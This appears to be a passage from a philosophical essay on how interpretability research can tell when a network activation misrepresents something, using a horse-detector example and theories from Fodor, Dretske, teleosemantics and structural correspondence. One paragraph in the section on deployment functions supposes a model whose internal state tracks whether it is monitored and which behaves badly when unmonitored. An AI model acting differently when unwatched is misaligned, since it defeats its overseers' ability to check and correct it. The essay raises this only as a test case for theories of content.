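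If the label is too narrow, the misfires should follow a pattern. The direction would fire strongly on donkeys, cows at night and statues of horses, and later layers would use the firing as one piece of evidence among several. The network might combine it with evidence of horns and correctly output "cow".

A badly placed threshold should produce misfires that lie just above it. The probe's weighted sum was 1.5 for the real horse, 1.0 for the cow at night and −1.25 for the cow in daylight. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1.25 would classify all three correctly. But the second cow at night had a sum of 4, and any threshold that excludes it also excludes the real horse, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain that misfire.

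### Fodor's disjunction problem

It is particularly hard to tell misrepresentation from a label that is too narrow. Jerry Fodor gave this problem its best-known form in 1984. As with the horse symbol at the start, if a symbol means whatever causes it, nobody can misapply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a dog symbol that a distant fox also causes. The symbol would then mean *dog or fox*, and anything else mistaken for a dog could be added to its meaning in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

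*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same problem for neural network activations. It also points out that a dog affects an activation through a chain of intermediate causes, such as the pattern of light the dog reflects. A theory based on causes has to explain why the activation stands for the dog rather than the light.

Statistics alone favour the broader label. Take the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, and suppose that all 45 misfires were cows at night and that it contained no others. The probe's output stays the same in each row below, and only the label changes:

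| Label | Hits | Misfires | Misses | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90 | 45 | 10 | 0.27 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 135 | 0 | 10 | 0.52 bits |
| Whatever makes the probe fire | 135 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 bits |

Adding the cows to the label removes every misfire and nearly doubles the mutual information. The last label fits perfectly but is useless, because it would fit any probe on any data. A researcher who chooses labels only by how well they correlate with the firings will therefore never find that a network has made a mistake.

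One response is that only causes that operate in normal conditions determine the content. If, in good light, the horse direction fires only for horses, then it means *horse*, and its firing for a cow in the dark is an error. This resembles Dretske's appeal to channel conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Fodor. First, the direction might mean *horse in good light* instead of *horse*. Second, even if it means *horse* in good light, we need a reason to think it keeps that meaning in the dark, when other things set it off. Normal conditions also don't exclude intermediate causes, since a horse in daylight still affects the network only through the pixels.

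Williams and colleagues say a theory of content is missing. Such a theory would explain why a vehicle represents cats and not cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed several, including some based on a vehicle's function, but none is generally accepted.

### Errors that look like mixed meanings

In the 2025 dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that most interpretability research has not dealt with this problem. Philosophers also began by looking for correlations and causal links between a mental state and the thing it represents, but those early theories failed because they could not account for the possibility of error.

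Suppose a network has a direction that represents horses, but the network sometimes makes mistakes. The direction will then fire for some cows at night and fail to fire for some horses. A researcher looking for a direction that fires if and only if there is a horse may reject this one. Another may find it but conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, like the InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Wentworth and Petersen argue that the apparent mixture of meanings would come from the network's mistakes.

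A search based on correlation could even favour the wrong direction. Suppose the network also carries accurate information about horses that it doesn't use. A probe trained on the true labels will rely on that information rather than on the flawed representation the network uses, so it will classify the cow at night correctly while the network gets it wrong. The probe's accuracy would then hide the mistake that the researcher wanted to explain.

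Petersen also asks whose standard makes a firing wrong. For an image classifier, people set the standard by deciding that only pictures of real cats should count as cats. The standard is less clear for a language model. A model that writes "the earth is flat" may have correctly predicted the next words of a text, in which case the sentence is false only by its readers' standard. Petersen wants an account in which a state can be wrong "by its own lights". The dialogue's candidate for this standard is what training has optimized a direction to do, though Wentworth isn't committed to that answer.

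The argument is convincing against methods that only correlate activations with inputs, but less so against experiments that edit activations. As one reader replied, the claim that a latent is "about the Golden Gate Bridge" can be shorthand for predictions about what the model will do if someone removes or amplifies that latent. If amplifying a direction makes a network draw horses in daylight, that is evidence that the direction represents *horse* rather than *horse or cow at night*, even if cows at night sometimes activate it.

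### What readers replied

Several other replies under *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* match the rival diagnoses. One is that the measuring method may be at fault. An autoencoder's latent for cats may also fire for raccoons because the network's own cat detector makes that error, or because the autoencoder's training introduced it.

In *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, Bloom describes how his team tested whether the language model Gemma-2-2b could identify the first letter of a word, then compared the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with probes. They could not find a set of 26 latents that accounted causally for the model's spelling. Bloom attributes this to "measurement error in the SAE method", not to the way the model spells. One such error is feature absorption, in which a latent for a particular word takes over the information about its first letter.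 The latent for that letter then does not fire, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had not identified the letter.

According to the reply about measurement, a detector can also be wrong without the whole network being wrong. Later layers may correct the error, or the network may have another detector elsewhere. Training rewards the whole network's performance, so one part can remain unreliable if other parts make up for it.

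Another reader blamed the choice of labels. Researchers who allow only labels for real things, such as "horse at night", should expect a mismatch with a direction that responds to "looks like a horse at night". This is a sensible reason to also test labels for appearances. But "looks like a horse to this network" would fit every firing of a horse detector, including its mistakes. A useful label describes the appearance without referring to the network's response, for example as a long neck and a large dark body, so that researchers can check whether other things with that shape also activate the direction.

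Another reader wondered whether networks need single-purpose detectors at all. A network could recognize objects perfectly using directions that each respond to a strange mixture like "horse or night cow or submarine", provided it has enough of them. If one direction responds to horses and to cows at night, and another responds to horses and to submarines, only a horse will make both fire strongly. The mixed meanings would be real, and neither firing would be a mistake, because the network identifies the horse from the two together.

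The most useful reply is that a firing for a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, *horse or cow at night* may accurately describe what the firing means. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light reveals a cow, the observer was wrong.

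A researcher could try this with a network that predicts the next frame of a video. The input shows the dark outline just before someone switches on a lamp. If the network predicts a horse when the real next frame shows a cow, and suppressing the direction makes it predict a cow, the misfire contributed to a real error. This avoids the disjunction problem for the prediction itself, because the researcher can compare the predicted and real frames pixel by pixel without first deciding what the direction means. The test is harder to apply to an image classifier, whose only prediction is a label.

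Another reply is that a mistaken representation usually contains many correct elements. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse may still be right that there is a large animal in the field and that other people would take it for a horse too. The reader who made this point thinks these correct elements are enough to make the representation about the cow. That explains how a mistaken thought can be about a particular object, but not why its content is *horse* rather than *horse or cow at night*. Without an explanation of that content, we can't count the misidentification among the incorrect elements.

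Another commenter noted that someone who only needs to predict a model's behaviour may not care whether a firing is an error or part of a mixed meaning, if the model does the same thing either way. The distinction matters more to someone trying to repair the model, who may need to correct only the errors.

### Harding's correction test

Harding proposes detecting misrepresentation with a correction test, which moves the activation towards the true label and checks whether the output gets better. The ablation test described earlier instead checks whether making an activation less informative about a feature worsens the output.

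Let $h$ be the activation, $a(h)$ the edited version, and $p$ the true probabilities of the labels for this input. For every plausible decoder $g$ of the feature, the edit must satisfy

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, g(a(h))) < D_{KL}(p \,\|\, g(h)).$$

Every decoder for the feature must move its prediction closer to the truth, so if the true label is certain, each must give it a higher probability. As in the ablation test, the readings of decoders for all other features must barely change. If the output improves, the activation misrepresented the feature on that input.

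Harding applies this to the earlier example, in which BERT supposedly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The true label is "noun", with probability 1. A researcher edits the activation so that every plausible decoder gives "noun" a higher probability for "waltzes", without changing the readings for other features, such as the part of speech of "danced". If BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activation misrepresented the word. If it does not, the proposed error is not in this activation, and the researcher can test others.

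The true label for the cow at night is "no horse". The table uses the two horse decoders and the grass decoder from the ablation example. The edit lowers the first neuron to 0.5, its value for the cow in daylight.

| | Activation | Horse, decoder A | Horse, decoder B | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| After | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Both horse decoders move towards the truth and the grass reading stays the same, so the edit qualifies. The researcher then runs the rest of the network. If its answer changes from "horse" to "cow", that is evidence that the original activation misrepresented the animal. If the probe instead misread a correct activation, the network was probably already answering "cow", and the edit should make little difference. The test separates the two diagnoses fairly well, except when later layers were already correcting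 an error at this one.

A harder problem to recognize is that the definition sets no threshold for how much an edit must improve the output. Suppose the network already outputs "cow" with low confidence, and the edit raises that confidence. If the researcher scores the output by its confidence in the right answer, the edit counts as an improvement, so the original activation counts as misrepresenting the cow. The same can happen with the real horse. Raising the first neuron from 2 to 2.4 increases the two horse readings from 0.82 and 0.88 to 0.89 and 0.97. If this also raises the network's confidence in "horse", the definition implies that the original activation misrepresented the horse, although both decoders had identified it correctly. Counting only edits that turn a wrong answer into a right one would avoid this.

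The test is weakest when the label may be too narrow. Suppose the first neuron responds to horse-like outlines, and a later layer classifies the animal as a horse based on the outline. The neuron has fired correctly, since the cow does have such an outline in the dark, and the mistake occurs later. Lowering the neuron would still change the answer to "cow", so the test would give the wrong location for the mistake. A decoder for outlines would show that the edit had changed another feature, but only if the researcher had trained one. Even with that decoder, there may be no edit that changes the horse readings without changing the outline reading. The ablation test has the same problem with correlated features.

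The result also depends on which feature the researcher chooses. If the feature is *horse or cow at night*, its true label for this photograph is "present". A correction would raise the first neuron's activation, which would probably make the network more confident in "horse" and worsen its output. The same activation then misrepresents *horse* but correctly represents *horse or cow at night*. Harding acknowledges that the three criteria do little to explain what makes content determinate.

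Still, the narrower label has an advantage that correlation could not reveal, because it helps explain why the network gave the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case using the matching task from earlier, in which a network follows the three-step algorithm almost perfectly, but on one input the part that checks whether two faces match treats different expressions as the same. They find it natural to say that this part misrepresents the faces, and that this may help explain the wrong answer. Although one could instead say that the part represents "the same, or this particular pair", the algorithm requires information about whether the faces match, and the part supplies it on the other inputs.

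### A correction experiment on verbs

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already tried something close to Harding's test in *Under the Hood*, which studied how a language model produces singular or plural verbs. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. It had to retain whether the subject was singular or plural across the several words before the verb, which often included nouns of the opposite number.

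The model chose the correct verb in 78.1% of ordinary test sentences and 70.7% of nonsense versions. Probes trained to read whether the verb was singular or plural from the second layer's memory averaged 91% accuracy when the model went on to choose correctly, but only 65% when it chose wrongly. In the sentences it got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, and they fell below chance after an intervening noun of the opposite number. This suggests that the memory often held the wrong number, since the probes would have been about 50% accurate if the information had been lost.

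Giulianelli and colleagues then paused the model just after the subject and changed its activations slightly, so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct number. When the model continued, its accuracy rose to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, a net reduction in errors of a third, and to 75.6% on nonsense ones, a net reduction of a sixth. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the edit it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one.

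This is good evidence that the model used what the probes read, and that errors in its state caused some of its wrong answers. But the edits also gave the model the correct answer, which could have helped even where the information was missing or faint instead of wrong. They also had little noticeable effect on the model's other predictions, but the method had no step to keep other features unchanged. Harding suggests a remedy. The researcher starts from the original activation $h_0$ and adjusts $h$ to minimize

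$$L_{CE}(p,\, g(h)) + \sum_Y \lambda_Y\, L_{CE}(g_Y(h_0),\, g_Y(h)),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term moves the decoder's prediction towards the true label. The others penalize changes in the readings for each other feature $Y$, with the weight $\lambda_Y$ reflecting how important it is to preserve that feature.

A network can give a wrong answer because its state is wrong or because later steps use a correct state incorrectly, so a wrong answer alone does not show that a particular activation was wrong. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a network that predicted grammatical endings in Basque, where both may have happened. Probes showed that when the network predicted the wrong ending, its state still encoded much of the information needed for the correct one, but some information was less reliable. In sentences with the verb *da* ("is"), a linear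 probe for whether a word was grammatically connected to the nearest verb was right 70% of the time when the network predicted the correct ending and 56% when it did not.

### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Harding's third criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the criterion with the slogan "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent."

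Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

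Harding included the criterion to help explain a system's failures. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, because the outcome also depends on how the system uses the representation. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map isn't the cause. Conversely, a map that gets only the highways right will work well for someone who drives only on highways.

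Harding could answer that the second map is accurate enough for that driver's task. Yetman thinks a general account of representation should not depend on a particular task, because having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

These examples are a stronger objection to the correction test than to the criterion. Correcting the side streets on the second map would not improve a trip along the highway, so by that test the map misrepresents nothing, even though most of it is wrong. Similarly, an activation can be wrong about a feature that doesn't affect the network's answer on a particular input. But the criterion requires only that a map can be wrong about side streets, and the example depends on that possibility.

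Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know that there is a horse in the field if there isn't one. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the brain state carrying the knowledge has no capacity for error. The same state could carry a false belief tomorrow, when the animal is a cow. Harding's criterion concerns a pattern of activations across many inputs, so the pattern only needs to be capable of misrepresenting some of them.

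The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a more modest role for the criterion in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Any adequate theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but that possibility doesn't determine what a state represents. A researcher can use the criterion to reject any theory on which an activation that fires for a cow at night could never be mistaken, but not to decide whether the activation represents *horse* or *horse or cow at night*.

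## What settles which feature an activation stands for?

If the horse direction can fire by mistake for a cow at night, something must make it stand for horses and not for "horse or cow at night". Philosophers who want a scientific account of meaning look for facts that don't involve meaning, because otherwise the explanation would be circular. The simplest candidates are what makes a direction fire and how often, which a probing experiment already measures.

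### Probability and causation alone

Theories built on such facts face what philosophers call the distality problem, as well as the disjunction problem. They have to explain why the direction stands for the horse and not for the reflected light or the pixels through which the horse affects the network.

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, asked whether a theory that uses only causes and their probabilities can avoid both problems. They began with eight basic theories based on four quantities. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, the direction fired on 90 of the 100 horses and misfired 45 times. Suppose the misfires are all on cows at night, and the direction does not fire on another 45 cows at night. Each time it fires, the immediate cause is the same horse-like outline in the pixels, which appears in no other photographs.

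| Quantity | Horse | Horse or cow at night | Horse-like outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the feature, given a firing | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probability of a firing, given the feature | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Rise in the feature's probability after a firing | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Rise in the probability of a firing, given the feature | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Each quantity yields two theories. In the first, the direction stands for whatever has the highest value of that quantity. In the second, it stands for whatever meets a fixed requirement, which is a value of 1 for the probabilities and any value above 0 for the rises. The two theories that require only a rise are equivalent, so there are seven distinct theories.

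"Horse" scores higher than "horse or cow at night" on the second and fourth quantities, because the direction fires more reliably for horses than for cows at night. It can't score higher on the first, since every photograph with a horse contains a horse or a cow at night. On the third, the disjunction scores higher because its rise of 0.81 is the sum of the rises for horses (0.57) and cows at night (0.24). A theory based on the third quantity therefore avoids the disjunction only when a firing makes the other cause less likely.

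The outline does at least as well as the others on every quantity, and for most of the theories this is no accident of the numbers. Let $B$ be a firing, $X$ a horse and $C$ the outline. If horses affect the direction only through the outline, then

$$P(B \mid X) = P(C \mid X)\,P(B \mid C) + \left[1 - P(C \mid X)\right]P(B \mid \text{not } C).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two probabilities. The outline makes a firing more likely, so $P(B \mid C)$ is the larger of the two, and the average can't exceed it. A firing is therefore never more likely given the horse than given the outline, however good the network is at recognizing horses.

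The theory that an activation stands for whatever is most probable given a firing can sometimes favour the horse over the causes between the horse and the firing. Horses seen from the side, from the front or lying down produce different patterns of pixels, and each pattern may be less probable than a horse. But this theory doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and "one of these patterns" may be more probable than a horse.

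Roche and Sober use a very lenient test, which a theory passes if it gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic. Even so, one basic theory avoided neither problem, one avoided only the distality problem and the others avoided only the disjunction problem. They also combined the theories into 240 hybrids, half requiring several conditions at once and half requiring at least one of several, but none avoided both problems. Theories based on the correlation coefficient or on mutual information avoided the disjunction problem but not the distality problem, so a more informative probe score would not help.

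Roche and Sober see promise in a different measure of how strongly a firing supports a feature. The third quantity in the table subtracts the feature's original probability from its probability after a firing. Squaring both probabilities before subtracting gives a theory that can avoid both problems. Roche and Sober admit that this measure looks strange and that nothing justifies squaring rather than, say, cubing. The measure also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both causes make a firing more likely, as is ordinarily the case with a misfire. In the table's example, the new measure gives 0.43 for "horse" and 0.96 for "horse or cow at night". Their result makes a strong case for looking beyond probabilities, though it does not refute every possible theory of this kind.

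### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution kept to causes but asked how they depend on one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a symbol means *horse* if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
- Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because horses do, while horses would still cause it if the other things did not.
- This dependence holds at any given moment, and is not merely a matter of which link came first.

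The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

Cows at night seem to fit the second condition. They activate the direction because they look like horses, so a network that stopped responding to horses would probably stop responding to them too. With better night photographs, the network could stop responding to cows and still respond to horses. On this theory, the direction means *horse*, and its activation for a cow is a mistake.

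The main objection is that the same reasoning favours taking the direction to stand for a pattern of pixels rather than for horses. Suppose horses activate the direction only through a single outline. If the network stopped responding to the outline, it would stop responding to horses. But if horses changed shape, they would no longer activate the direction, while the outline still would. The response to horses depends on the response to the outline, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the direction stands for the outline. If horses activate the direction through many patterns, the network could stop responding to any one of them and still respond to the others, and there may be no basic link on which all the rest depend.

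Another objection is that electrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not the animal had ever responded to horses, which violates the second condition. This objection is especially pressing for artificial networks because researchers do the equivalent whenever they edit an activation. Critics also ask why a fox should trigger the neurons for *dog* only because dogs do. The natural answer is that we mistake the fox for a dog, but that already assumes the neurons mean *dog*.

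### What past selection adds

Other theories add a requirement about function. A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people could use it to measure either. Using it in a thermometer gives it the function of indicating temperature, even when a change in pressure disturbs the reading. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander developed teleosemantics, a family of theories that applies this idea to mental states. On these theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating or helping the animal respond to.

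Nobody designed animals, so these theories usually define a part's function by its history. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the dominant view, on which a part's function is the past effect that explains why the part still exists. The heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive. Likewise, the function of neurons in the visual cortex is to detect edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, they fire where there is no edge, so they malfunction and misrepresent the scene.

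A function doesn't have to be performed often. If missing a predator could be fatal, an animal may do best with a predator detector whose firings are mostly false alarms. The detector would still represent predators, which theories that say a signal represents its most probable cause can't easily accommodate.

But history leaves some room for dispute about what the function is. Suppose rabbits evolved neurons that fire when a dog approaches and make the rabbit freeze. Fodor asked why these neurons represent dogs and not things that look like dogs, since a rabbit that froze for either would survive equally well. Millikan and Neander replied that avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success, because lookalikes don't eat rabbits. But by that reasoning the neurons might represent predators in general.

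The possible answers differ more clearly in the case of toads. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states evolved because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Neander takes the states to represent small, dark, moving objects. Another theorist could say that they represent flies, because flies explain why the states were useful. If a toad snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past, its state is correct on Neander's account but mistaken on the other.

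The same choice arises for the horse direction. Its response to the cow at night was correct if its function is to respond to a horse-like outline, but a misrepresentation if its function is to indicate horses. A history of success can be cited for either function, so it isn't enough to decide between them.

Some philosophers doubt that evolution shapes individual neurons, because brains vary too much and change too easily with experience. Dretske therefore looked to learning. On his account, a teacher trains someone to apply a mental symbol to dogs, and if a fox triggers the symbol after training ends, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered the symbol during training too, had the learner met one, so one could just as well conclude that the symbol means "dog or fox". Appealing to what the teacher meant to teach would assume meaning, which the account is supposed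 to explain.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilized. An internal state has content if the system uses that state's relation to the world to produce the outcome. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses how the theory handles Swampman, the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary perfect copy of a person, created when lightning strikes a swamp. On this theory, Swampman's states have no settled content at first because he has no history, but they gain content as he interacts with the world and learns from feedback.

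By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained horse classifier would not yet represent horses. It would label the same photographs correctly, and every probe and edit would give the same result as on the trained network.

### Does training select single directions?

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Goldstein and Levinstein, think training can supply the history that teleosemantics requires. Goldstein and Levinstein compare weights that reduce prediction error to traits that improve an animal's chances of survival, because both tend to persist. They point out that mutations are random while training changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they consider this difference irrelevant because they think either process establishes a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

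Even if a network as a whole has a goal, a given direction in its activations may have no function. It can be a by-product, like the thumping of a heart, which helps a doctor but doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Probes can succeed on features that don't help with the task a network was trained on, and even on untrained networks, so a successful probe is no evidence that training selected the direction for carrying the information the probe reads.

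In one respect, training is more precise than natural selection. Animals live or die as wholes, whereas the usual training method calculates a separate adjustment for each weight from its effect on the loss. One can also ask about a direction's effect on a particular photograph. Let $L$ be the loss and $a$ the strength with which the direction fires. If

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} > 0,$$

a slightly weaker firing would have reduced the loss, so that photograph pushed the weights towards firing less. If the value is negative, it pushed them towards firing more. The actual change combines such pushes from many photographs, and a push against firing for cows may lose to a stronger push in favour of firing for horses.

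This gives "was firing at cows at night ever selected against?" a fairly exact meaning. The answer depends on the training data:

- **No cows at night:** nothing pushed against the firing. This is Fodor's fox again.
- **Cows at night labelled "cow":** if the firing made the network less confident in "cow", training pushed against it. If later layers used the animal's horns to reach the right answer anyway, there may have been almost no push.
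- **Cows at night labelled "horse" by mistake:** training rewarded the firing, if it helped to produce the label.

Defenders of training-based functions have a good reply to the first case: the direction's successes in training all involved horses, so "or cow at night" adds nothing to the explanation of them. But "horse-like outline" explains those successes as well as "horse" does, because every horse the direction helped to identify also had the outline. Training history can therefore rule out features that played no part in training, but not features that always accompanied horses there.

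The third case is awkward for a different reason: a strict historical account seems to imply that the direction correctly indicates "horse or cow at night", since training rewarded it for both. One could say that training was supposed to teach *horse* and that the labels were wrong, but that appeals to the intentions of the people who assembled the dataset, just as Dretske's theory seemed to need the teacher's.

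*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies a further limit of teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents in a system already organized to use its states, but not how that organization first arises. Early in training, a direction may fire for horses before any later layer responds to it consistently. The theory can assign the direction a function once one does, but the fact that training selected the direction doesn't establish when it began to represent anything.

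### Words or things?

For a language model, what counts as success in training is less clear. Suppose a direction fires when a text is about horses and makes words such as "saddle" and "stable" more probable. In training, the model's predictions were correct if they matched the next word of the text, whether or not there was a horse anywhere. The direction might therefore stand for a topic of conversation rather than an animal.

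Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two conditions for a model's states to be about things. One is that the states carry information about those things, which they argue text can supply indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby.

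The other condition is the right history of selection. In a later Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most straightforward case on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. If training rewards true answers, success depends on how the world is, so a state that helps the model answer correctly about horses may persist because of what it indicates about horses.

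The argument depends on the assumption that training rewards truth. People or other AI systems often rate the answers, and if they share a false belief about horses, training may reward answers that repeat it. When a program can check an answer, as with much computer code, the reward depends more closely on whether the answer is correct. Because of this difference, researchers have to examine the training history for each task.

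Goldstein and Levinstein think learning to predict the next word can be enough to give a model states about the world. Some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training might select states that track the world as a means to predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the point more tentatively and consider it most plausible for formal domains, such as board games. Othello-GPT is a good example, since tracking the discs helped it predict legal moves. But in Othello the list of moves determines the position, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call the rules of such games a kind of language. Success at Othello is therefore little evidence about whether text alone can give a model states about horses.

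Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the possibility that a network's contents match no human concept. Its training rewards may favour a way of dividing up the world that we have no words for. In that case "horse" and "horse or cow at night" could both be wrong.

### Functions from users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that an AI system gets its functions from people's intentions instead of from its training. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text.

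A component gets its function from what it contributes to the function of the whole. The philosopher Hurshman objects that engineers usually don't know what a network's components do, so they can't have intentions about them. In reply, the abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. On this account, that makes forming the plates a function of the minerals.

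Suppose people use an image classifier to find horses, and the direction contributes by indicating horses. Its firing for a cow at night is then a failure, whether or not cows at night appeared in training and however anyone labelled them. The abstract argues that this account suits interpretability research, which mostly aims to explain how well a model performs its present tasks. The account also easily handles the third training case above, where mistaken labels rewarded the firing.

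But whether an activation misrepresents a photograph now depends on who is using the network. If a railway company uses the same classifier to detect large animals on the track, a firing for a cow at night contributes exactly as it should. Two identical networks could therefore process the same photograph and only one of them misrepresent it. This is less strange given the thermometer example, since identical columns of mercury can measure different things. But it means that the content comes partly from human minds, as the meaning of a road sign does.

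That is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what a network represents regardless of what its users want. Suppose a model has a state that indicates whether anyone is monitoring it, and the model behaves badly when the state indicates that no one is. Users don't want this behavior, so the state doesn't contribute to the model's deployment function, and the account gives no reason to say that the state represents monitoring. On training-based theories, the state can represent monitoring if information about monitoring helped the model earn reward.

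Intentions alone also don't settle whether the direction stands for *horse* or for the outline. The user wants to find horses, but the direction might help by detecting outlines, which later layers combine with other evidence. To find out, a researcher still has to study how the parts of the network work together.

### Maps instead of signals

The theories so far treat a firing as a signal. Theories of structural correspondence start from whole patterns instead. A structural correspondence assigns internal states to things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things, as relations between marks on a map match relations between places.

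Williams gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. Models of route planning suggest that the rat can use this network to find a short way to a goal without first walking there.

Language models contain correspondences like these. In BERT and two related models, prompts that mention similar colours produce similar activations. The match between the arrangement of these activations and the arrangement of colours in human perception is modest but statistically significant. Other researchers found directions along which language models place events in roughly the order they occurred.

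Williams warns against concluding from such findings that the models represent colours or dates. Almost any structure corresponds to almost any other if there is enough freedom in how they are matched. A correspondence supports a claim of representation only if the system uses it and it explains the system's success. That success may instead come from a match with a different structure. For example, if the way people use colour words mirrors the relations between colours, a model of word use will also correspond to the colours, but its predictions may succeed because it matches word use.

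On this approach, the network has put the cow at night in the wrong place on its map if it places the photograph close to photographs of horses and far from those of cows, and uses these distances to identify animals. An isolated firing has no content, because content depends on where a point lies relative to others.

However, the distality problem returns in a new form. Horses, donkeys and cows differ in shape, and their outlines differ in much the same ways, so a map of animals may serve equally well as a map of outlines. If the map is of outlines, the cow at night is placed correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several domains can share one structure, and they suggest combining structure with other conditions. Different models have also been found to arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that this shows the models have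 similar structures, but not what those structures represent.

### Content relative to an explanation

There may be no single right answer about the cow. Baker and colleagues describe how the content researchers assign to a state depends on what they want to explain. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds identically to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. A researcher interested only in what information the region carries can say it correctly represents "a face or a face-like object". If the researcher wants to explain how people recognize one another, the response to the outlet is an error, because treating an outlet as a face doesn't help with that task.

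Describing the task differently can also change the content. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to run through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because the rat could use it to judge whether it could climb out. Baker and colleagues do not think that the two descriptions conflict, and they do not offer a way to decide which should take priority.

Another approach determines a state's content by its role in an abstract account of the system's computation. In the matching task described earlier, a state can mean "these two pictures are the same" because it plays the role of that step in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues add that the vehicle is generally not a neuron, or even a set of neurons. It may be something that a researcher can change only by replacing part of the network's computation. If so, the question of what a particular direction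 stands for may be badly posed, because the direction is only part of the vehicle.

The relative view allows two correct explanations of the cow at night. We can say that the direction misrepresented the cow as a horse, which helps explain why the classifier gave the wrong label. We can also say that the direction correctly indicated a horse-like outline, which helps explain what one layer contributes to the next. These explanations conflict only if we treat each as giving the one true content.

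Researchers can still have good reason to reject a proposed content. "Whatever makes the direction fire" explains neither the wrong label nor the layer's contribution, and an explanation can fail when a researcher edits the activation or tries new photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think the traditional worry about exactly determinate content is misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. I find this persuasive for the choice between *horse* and *outline*, where each label belongs to a useful explanation. But it requires researchers to name the task when they name the content. "This direction represents horses" is incomplete without the task, just as "this layer carries usable information" is incomplete without the decoder.

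### Looking beyond the network

Nearly all these theories imply that the weights and activations of the trained network are not enough to determine what a direction stands for. They send the researcher to different places for the rest:

| Theory | What to examine besides the trained network |
|---|---|
| Probability and causation | How often horses, cows at night and the patterns of light they produce occur where the network operates |
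| Asymmetric dependence | Whether altered versions that no longer respond to horses still respond to cows at night, and the reverse |
| Selection in training | The training data, the labels or rewards, and saved versions of the network from during training |
| Shea's task functions | Which outcomes feedback has stabilized, in training or since |
| Deployment functions | What designers and users want the system to do, and what they count as failure |
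| Structural correspondence | The relations among animals, and among rivals such as outlines or words |
| Explanation-relative content | Which behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and how the researcher describes the task |

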